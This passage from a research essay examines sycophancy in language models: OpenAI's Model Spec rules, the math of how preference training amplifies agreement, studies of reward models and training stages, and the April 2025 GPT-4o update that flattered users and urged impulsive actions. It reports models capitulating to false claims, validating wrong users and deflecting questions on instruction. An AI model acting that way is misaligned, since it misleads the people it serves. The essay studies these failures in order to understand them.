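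Volunteers rated politeness, on a scale from rude to polite, separately from quality. OpenAI's question about a customer assistant uses a single yes or no for both courtesy and competence. With separate ratings, a researcher can check whether graders gave higher quality scores to the polite replies among those that were equally accurate.

LAION also gave rules to the volunteers who played the user. It asked them to vary how polite they were, so that some conversations would include rude users, but told them not to request harmful content that the assistant would have to refuse. If the volunteers complied, the data would contain many patient replies but relatively few polite refusals for a model to learn from. The guidelines also banned pasting in text from ChatGPT, which would have kept out that model's manners when volunteers obeyed.

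### What OpenAI now asks of its models

OpenAI has since published the *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave, with sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. The section on sycophancy in the October 2025 version says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time." The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. If users give their own view, the model may acknowledge it or empathize with their reasons for holding it, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. The polite, firm reply about the kettle follows this rule.

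OpenAI still wants plenty of warmth. One sample user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem is a violation, because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The compliant reply is at least as complimentary, but it does mention the syllables, which is the difference that matters to OpenAI. It introduces its advice with "If I were to suggest anything," and assures the user that ignoring the pattern is fine in a modern haiku. Cheng and colleagues would probably count some of this as validation and indirect language.

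White lies also count as violations. In another sample, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The compliant reply begins "I'm really sorry you're going through this" and then says that the assistant can't predict what she will do. The violating reply says that she'll forgive him if he is truly sorry.

OpenAI treats both giving in to the user and giving a stock refusal as violations. In one example, a user asks why the model won't write erotica. The approved reply explains that current policy doesn't allow explicit material and offers help with characters and plot. Replying only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a violation because it refuses to engage. Telling the user he has made a really good case and starting on the story is also a violation, because it lets him sway the model's reading of the policy. More generally, if the model can't carry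 out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so explicitly and then do what it can with the rest.

### Tone can follow the setting, but facts shouldn't

The rules don't all have the same authority. Context can override defaults about tone, so a model may become more formal or more consoling without being asked. Only explicit instructions can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says these shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes."

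Under OpenAI's rules, an order number and an annoyed customer may make a model more apologetic, but they shouldn't make it more willing to agree that 30 days is 60. If researchers confirmed the earlier prediction that models give in more often when a conversation merely looks like customer service, that behavior in an OpenAI model would be a violation of the company's published rules, not just an unwelcome side effect of politeness.

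A company can also use explicit instructions to make a support bot evasive. OpenAI gives the example of a company that calls its bot Fred, doesn't want users to know which model it runs on, and tells it to claim ignorance or lightly deflect the question. The model is supposed to comply by telling users who ask that it isn't sure, although OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may still break its usage policies. An outside tester who sees only the replies could wrongly attribute the evasion to training.

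The imagined employee has changed since 2022. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a "high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own decisions and doesn't steer them toward an agenda. This assistant is still a helpful worker, but the description emphasizes honesty, whereas the earlier question for close calls emphasized what the customer would rather receive.

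According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised its rules on how models should refuse in September 2025, so that replies near a safety limit would be more helpful and more open about the limit. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a problem the sock question had exposed more than four years earlier. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits."

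### From the written rules to the replies

A model may still flatter users after its developer publishes a rule against flattery. OpenAI describes its rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with them.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations, with help from language models, to cover 225 of the spec's requirements. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement may come from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

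These totals cover everything from following instructions to handling dangerous requests, so a model could score well overall and still flatter people. Each requirement has fewer than three tests on average, and the tests are simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe leave longer and more adversarial conversations for later versions. A customer who insists for the third time that the return window is 60 days would be a harder test than most of these.

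OpenAI also adjusts its models' tone in response to user feedback. The March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, which should make the model less evasive. OpenAI says the update also cut back on "overly declarative phrasing" that could interrupt the flow of a conversation. Users may well find a less declarative model more pleasant, but a customer who is wrong about a deadline needs to be told so directly.

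## How ratings turn agreeable manners into a reward

A rater who compares two replies usually records only a choice, which doesn't show whether the preferred reply was more accurate, more courteous or more willing to agree. Preference training can still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

### From choices to scores

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a reward r and predicts that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

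P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

is the logistic function. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If 55% of raters pick an agreeable reply to the kettle customer over a firm one, the formula gives a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible result is

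π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e², or about 7.4. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the agreeable one rises from 50% to about 88%. With β = 1 it would rise only to 55%, the same as its share of the raters' votes. A weaker penalty exaggerates whatever the raters preferred.

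The 88% figure is illustrative because it assumes that only two replies exist, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. Training can also amplify a preference for accuracy. If raters could see the policy page and this added 0.30 to the firm reply's reward, training would reduce the agreeable reply's share from 50% to 27%.

### Courtesy and concession

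The 55% could reflect two different preferences. Suppose that courtesy adds 0.4 to a reply's reward and conceding the false deadline subtracts 0.2. These raters dislike capitulation, but the polite capitulation still scores 0.2 higher than the blunt refusal, so they prefer it 55% of the time.

If a reward model is trained only on pairs of this kind, the data don't show which feature the raters preferred. The reward model might assign 0.1 each to courtesy and concession, which fits the data equally well. It would then score the polite capitulation above the polite refusal, although the raters would have ranked them the other way around. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a language model trained on those scores would capitulate 73% of the time instead of 12%.

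The remedy is to have raters compare polite refusals with equally polite concessions. Without such pairs, rewarding politeness can teach a model to defer even when nobody wanted it to.

### How much raters favor agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate these preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label how the replies differed in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, friendliness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer a reply, with the other features held constant.

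No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, so the invented 55% is realistic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. The regression had separate terms for politeness, friendliness and empathy, so a taste for good manners doesn't fully explain this, at least to the extent that GPT-4 could tell the features apart. Raters also favored truthful replies.

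Agreement is sometimes warranted, as when a customer correctly says that the window is 30 days. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They did this for three collections of human choices.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable |
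|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the replies were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

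Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

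Raters evidently reward misplaced agreement more in some datasets than in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role matters, since a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favorite while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking about values. That makes it more plausible that telling raters to imagine a customer assistant, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could change their choices. But the datasets also contain different questions and replies from different models, so the rater's role may not explain the difference. Rewarding even correct agreement can cause trouble later, because if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good without learning to check the claim.

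### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing against a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.) Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(r/β) among its agreeing and correcting replies. Training changes the probability of agreeing by

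p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the kettle example, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀ and p is 50%, so agreement rises by 38 points, as before. The same reward adds little agreement when the starting model is already confident in the facts. If that model accepted the false deadline only 1% of the time, the reward would raise this to just 7%.

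When optimization is very light, the condition is simpler, and agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model can give one correction or any of 20 agreeing replies. Nineteen of these beat the correction 55% of the time, and the other, which invents a returns policy, beats it 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 52% of the comparisons, but the terrible one lowers their average reward to slightly below that of the correction. Light optimization would therefore make the model agree a little less. Strong optimization would make it agree far more, because it can learn to drop the terrible reply and keep the other 19.

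The researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did on roughly 30–40%. As N grew, best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies, produced more agreement on that 30–40% and less on the rest.

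Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects in Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model gave more favorable feedback on texts that users said they liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it didn't become much more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced the last two kinds of sycophancy. They fell further when the researchers added a request for truthful replies that ignored the user's false beliefs, which suggests that the reward model could distinguish truthful replies from sycophantic ones and still score a sycophantic one higher.

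In another of their tests, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model rated a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than agreement, though agreement still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore a preference for fuller answers. With such a reward model, a shop's reply that refuses a return is likely to score higher if it explains the return window and mentions the warranty than if it only says no.

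Human crowdworkers also chose agreement over an explained correction in more than 35% of the hardest cases. These workers weren't the users who had the misconceptions, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so some were probably fooled. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, in which raters reward what they themselves believe, from favoring a reply because it feels supportive or saves the user's face. Only the second resembles a service norm. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief.

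### Saving face in the comparisons

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their work on social sycophancy, tests both models and preference data for face-saving. Three of its four measures come from the earlier version: validation, indirectness and framing (accepting the user's assumptions). On the same requests for advice, the average rates for eleven models were within about four points of the earlier ones and still far above the rates for people.

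The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, doesn't depend on a human baseline. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum in which the crowd had cleared the person asking, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. Whatever its moral views, a model should side with the same person both times. On average, the models cleared the person asking in both versions of 48% of the conflicts. The rates ranged from 15% for the Claude and Gemini models to 68% for a small Llama model.

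If ratings cause this behavior, the replies that raters prefer should show more of it. Cheng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets, and those in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behavior | Advice questions: preferred | Advice questions: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
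| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were small but statistically significant, while the difference in framing was not significant. Under Cheng and colleagues' distinction between expression and content, raters rewarded agreeable manners but showed no measurable preference for accepting the user's assumptions. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a compatible pattern, in which preferred replies were slightly more positive in tone and refusals did little to distinguish them from rejected replies.

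This is roughly what one would expect if raters liked a customer-service manner. It doesn't show that they were applying a service norm, since friends and doctors validate people too. That preference also doesn't explain why the models readily accept a user's framing. Indirectness can affect content as well as style. A customer who is told that eligibility "can depend on several factors" still doesn't know whether he can return his kettle.

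### What people like when they are in the wrong

Raters often judge conversations in which they have no stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested replies on people who were, or imagined being, the user. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved.

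Participants rated the side-taking replies 9–15% higher in quality. In direct comparisons of chatbots, people also trusted the agreeable one 6–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. In the live chats, taking participants' side made them 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments didn't test whether apologies also make people more likely to return to a chatbot.

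One of the experiments varied agreement and manner separately. Its 804 participants read replies that were either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and that either supported or criticized them. The warmer style did not significantly change how highly people rated the reply or how likely they were to return. Its only significant effect was to reduce the advantage that supportive replies had in moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity.

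This result can be reconciled with the finding of Isley and colleagues that people prefer receptive wording when the verdict stays the same. In that study, softer wording mattered mainly for blunt comments from the Reddit forum and hardly at all for model-written replies, and the neutral replies in the newer experiment also came from a model. People may penalize rudeness heavily and give little credit for extra warmth. If so, politeness beyond a basic level would raise a model's ratings only slightly, and agreeing with the user would raise them more.

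The critical replies in these experiments told people that they had behaved badly. A shop can refuse a request without criticizing the customer, and Delta's maxim ruled out such criticism. The experiments had no neutral condition, in part because participants often interpreted neutral replies as approval. It would be useful to know whether disappointment alone would lead customers to mark down a refund refusal that explains the rule and doesn't blame them.

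### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings may have changed a model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

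The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous."

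Before OpenAI released the new version, the usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response. The airline surveys that Hochschild described similarly did not cover whether the staff's information was correct.

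Users who press the thumbs-up button have no rater guidelines, and nobody has asked them to imagine a customer assistant. If their votes made the model sycophantic, their preference for agreement was enough to cause it, without any written service norm. But OpenAI's explanation is tentative, and the update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the votes contributed.

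The buttons do resemble service work in that the customer grades the server. Delta combined a script with letters from passengers. OpenAI used customers' ratings without a script and still got a model that was eager to please. The service influence in this case would be the decision to treat customer satisfaction as a measure of quality, which would push the model toward whatever customers happen to like.

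### Service values in an automated judge

A second experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which a language model did the grading, comes closest to directly testing written norms. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules resembled an extreme service script. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The one for user-centricity favored treating users as the authority on their own situation.

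The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such values. Each value had two copies, one trained with a judge that favored the value and the other with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and all 20 pairs showed it by the end. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

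Written rules that sound kind can make a model more deferential, even when nobody asks for deference. But the effect was modest, and the researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Empathy, the value closest to "I know just how you feel," was a partial exception, because rewarding its opposite did not bring inappropriate agreement below the neutral level. The harm seems to come from rules that discourage correction, and a company could write a service script that asks for empathy without including such rules.

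None of these studies compares service conversations with other kinds, so they can't separate a service norm from a general preference for agreement. Public reward models make a first test easy. A researcher could score the polite refusal and the polite capitulation about the kettle, with the shop's policy included in the prompt, and then score equally courteous replies to a user who insists on the wrong date for a battle. Over several hundred matched pairs, a general preference for agreement should raise the concession's relative score about equally in both settings, while a service norm should raise it more in the shop. The result would apply only to preference training, though, and Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning contributes more to sycophancy.

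## Which training stage makes models defer

The evidence against supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from three open models. OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) went through pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. SmolLM3 (3 billion) had a similar preference stage but no final reinforcement learning round. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on the published version from each stage.

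SycEval tests models on questions about mathematics and medicine. A second model argues for a wrong answer, with support ranging from a plain assertion to an invented journal article, and the score is how often the tested model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. In a test by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time. The third test is ELEPHANT, the measure of face-saving from Cheng's team, and the table shows the average of four of its rates.

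| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
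| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training, and at least 85% of its final score. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average.

SFT doesn't always make models more deferential, though. On SycEval, every base model dropped correct answers more often than its fine-tuned successor did. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% after a stage of reasoning practice before SFT, then more than doubled during SFT. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in the last round of training, which rewarded checkable answers rather than user approval.

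### More validation, but not more of everything

The largest increases at SFT were in manners. On ELEPHANT's open-ended advice questions, OLMo 3 validated the user's feelings in 26.4% of replies before SFT and 83.9% after. The share of indirect replies rose from 35.3% to 89.0%.

Part of this jump is an artifact of malformed replies. Only 36% of the base model's replies were coherent and relevant. Many of the others looped or invented extra turns of conversation, which made them unlikely to comfort the user. Among the coherent, relevant replies, the base model validated the user 47.1% of the time and was indirect 58.8% of the time, which reduces the jumps from more than 50 points each to 37 and 30. Base models did even worse on the moral conflicts that ELEPHANT presents from both sides. OLMo 3's base model cleared the person asking in both versions of 98.6% of the conflicts, and SmolLM3's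 did so in 0.1%, because each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the story.

Before any fine-tuning, the three base models accepted the user's framing in 80–86% of their replies to the advice questions. This is more often than people do, and the rates were even higher among coherent replies. In the terms Cheng's team uses, SFT mostly changed how the models expressed themselves, and much of their deference about content was already there.

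Preference training then made OLMo 3 gentler but also more willing to question the asker's story. On posts where the Reddit crowd had blamed the person asking, its rate of validation rose from 74.0% to 87.6% and its rate of indirectness from 65.8% to 83.9%, while the share of replies that accepted the asker's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. Tülu 3 also became more indirect, but its acceptance of the asker's framing barely changed. Evidently a model can become softer in manner without becoming more deferential, which is a problem for the last of the three links in the service hypothesis.

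### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also investigated which training data could be responsible. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had the model read 450 of the opinion questions twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other answer. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length one. The resulting direction, v, should correspond to agreeing with the user, because only the answer differs within each pair.

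They checked the direction by adding it to the models' activations while the models replied to 20 people seeking approval. One had written a wedding toast that begins "Marriage is like a dishwasher, because it exists." At the highest strength, a judge's sycophancy score (out of 100) rose from 23 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28 for OLMo 3.

A training example x then receives the score

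s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v,

where a(x) is the model's average activation over the reply and μ is the average for all the sampled training data. A positive score means that the example lies further in the direction of agreement than a typical one.

SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, though preference data scored somewhat higher for OLMo 3 and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3. But the models saw far more SFT examples, from 7 times as many for Tülu 3 to 43 times as many for SmolLM3, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets. The claim that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy is based on these two findings.

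The highest-scoring datasets are odd, however. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top set consists of arithmetic problems. In one, a beef farmer doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. In another, a father needs to work out the cost of tickets and snacks for a trip to the pool with his three children. The replies do the arithmetic without deferring to anyone. OLMo 3's second-highest set consists of Python exercises. SmolLM3's top set contains summaries, including one of an email in which a man is pleased with a project's progress, so the model is only reporting someone else's agreement.

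The lowest-scoring SFT set for Tülu 3 is OpenAssistant's, which volunteers wrote under LAION's rules about staying polite. Its sample reply explains that straining batter isn't strictly necessary but makes it smoother. OLMo 3's lowest set teaches the use of software tools, and the example is an apologetic refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't find the 3rd largest number in a list." (The researchers scored only 35 replies from this set.)

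If we trust the measure, these results count against the service hypothesis. Apologies and courteous writing should score high if the models represent them as a kind of giving in, but they score low. The measure is hard to trust, though, because a word problem about a family trip to the pool scores highest. It may be that v partly measures consistency with a character sketch, since it came from questions where the agreeable answer is the one that fits the person described, and the answer to a word problem must also fit its description. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why a general mathematics set scores high.

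Some of the researchers' own checks also raise doubts. Strong steering made models favor the answer "Agree" even when the user's opinions called for "Disagree." For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets depended heavily on whether v came from the base model or the final one. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3. The test results in the table don't use v, so these problems don't affect them.

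Preference training may still be responsible. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data, so OLMo 3 could have copied a habit of validation that raters had rewarded in those models. Yang and colleagues took a first step toward checking this by scoring human-written replies from Reddit. The replies that users preferred scored higher in only about 52% of pairs, but people voting on Reddit may want different things from people rating an assistant.

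### Influence and firmness

A model may drop a correct answer because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because it was already unsure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured these two causes separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints, covering four base models of 7–8 billion parameters and the models trained from them, on multiple-choice questions. They measured the probability that the model gave to each option instead of grading written replies.

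The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces this lead, or the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it. A *flip* occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives "30 days" a probability of 60% and "60 days" a probability of 30%. Its gap is log(60/30), or 0.69. A customer writes that the window is 60 days, which lowers the gap by 2, to −1.31. The model now considers "60 days" almost four times as likely as "30 days" and changes its answer. A fine-tuned version starts at 96% and 2%, a gap of 3.87. The same message lowers its gap by 2, to 1.87, so it still answers "30 days." Counting changed answers would make the fine-tuned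 model look more resistant, although the customer influenced both models equally.

The real models behaved much like this. Post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining, multiplied their typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed little on three of the four question sets. When a user wrote "I think the answer is B" before a question, the released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the statement pushed them toward that answer no less strongly. The larger lead also makes them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one.

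Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. A professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and a user insisting on an answer generally moved it more than a professor stating one. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, a base model and its released descendant ranked the two claims in the same order. So a model doesn't need to have learned from service dialogues to be swayed by an insistent customer. But not all of this influence is deference, because just mentioning an answer as one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor stating it.

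### Objections after the answer

The models behaved differently in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives neither a reason nor an alternative. Abandoning a correct answer in response is the plainest form of capitulation. Yao and colleagues could measure it in three of the four base models because the other stopped answering with a letter. Those three mostly kept their answers. When the researchers divided the answers into fifths by firmness, the base models gave up at most 20% in nearly every group and close to none in the firmest.

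The post-trained models almost always gave in more readily than base models that had been equally firm. The released versions dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Tülu 3 gave in most after SFT and somewhat less after preference training. OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, gave in more after every training stage.

Models switched answers even more often when the user named an alternative. If the user replied "I think the answer is B," the post-trained models switched to B in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. The released Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did, so post-training doesn't have to produce this result.

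These findings suggest that two kinds of deference may have different sources. Models could learn to defer to a claim in the question from human text in general, since base models do it too. Giving up an answer when the user objects without giving a reason seems to require something that post-training adds. Service dialogues could be part of that, but so could any examples in which the assistant accepts whatever the user says next.

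The experiment measures only single-letter answers from fairly small models after one objection, which limits what it can show about support bots. A model that had to explain its answer or look up the order might behave differently.

### Why the findings conflict

Differences between the two studies' tests can explain why base models abandoned 59–78% of correct answers on SycEval but held firm against a bare objection. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and half of the rebuttals come before the question, where base models are known to be easy to sway. For the other half, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", a strong cue to revise. Greater firmness can also explain why the SycEval scores fell after SFT, since a firmer model changes its answer less often under the same pressure.

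Preference training had a large effect on OLMo 3 in one study and a small one in the other. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged models on 1,000 questions the models had answered correctly. When the objection named no alternative answer, OLMo 3 gave up 12.5% of its answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. When it did name one, OLMo 3 gave up about 97% at both stages. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals all named an answer, which may be why they saw a rise of only 3.3 points. Tülu 3's rate fell instead, from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO.

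Blank and colleagues traced the difference to the models that wrote the preference data. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model capitulated in 13.6% of cases and the smaller one in 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that capitulated more than a third of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

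The preference pairs themselves don't appear to reward deference. Only 11 of the 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and the preferred reply never wrongly gives in. The preferred replies also don't agree with users more often than the rejected ones do. When only one reply in a pair endorses a user's false premise, it is the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Preference training can therefore make a model capitulate even if no rater rewarded capitulation, so reading the entire dataset may not reveal that a model trained on it will be deferential.

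Yao and colleagues think their distinction also explains much of an older dispute. By their account, Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base models because they stated the user's opinion in the prompt, whereas Hong and colleagues, who found that alignment tuning increases sycophancy, tested pushback in conversation. Other studies they cite are harder to explain this way. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues reported that base models of 3–4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time.

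Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most directly conflicting result in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer or a set of wrong examples, and counted the correct answers that changed to match the cue. Four of the five base models produced only 0.2–3.9% as many changes as their released versions. Yet the five model families include the four in which Yao and colleagues found base models flipping more often than released ones. Both teams put the cue in the prompt, so the distinction between prompts and conversations doesn't explain the conflict. The counting method might, because Gupta and colleagues compared numbers of changed answers, not the share of correct answers that changed. A base model that got few questions right without the cue would have few correct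 answers to lose.

Qwen2.5 was the exception, as its base model changed its answers even more often than the released version. Its developers had used chat models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. The behavior of a base model trained this way can't be attributed to human writing alone.

### Taking the service dialogues out

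Comparing training stages can't show whether service dialogues affect deference, because every stage mixes them with other data. The direct test is to remove them from the training mix and measure the effect. Yang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Blank and colleagues report no such test.

The closest experiment to removing service dialogues is Blank and colleagues' attempt to clean OLMo 3's preference data. They used the model's activations to find the pairs most closely linked to capitulation and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the model capitulated about as much as before. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so whatever taught the behavior was spread thinly across the whole set. Removing service dialogues might also change little, because the remaining examples could teach the same habit.

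Tülu 3 would be a good subject for an experiment on whether service encounters in SFT data make models defer, since its 939,000 SFT examples are public. Researchers would first label the service encounters with a classifier and check a sample by hand. They would then train four copies of the same base model. The first would get the original data. The second would get other conversations of similar length in place of the service encounters. The third would get the original data with the same number of examples removed at random, to show how much any change to the data matters. The fourth would get the original data with the stock apologies and thanks removed from the service encounters.

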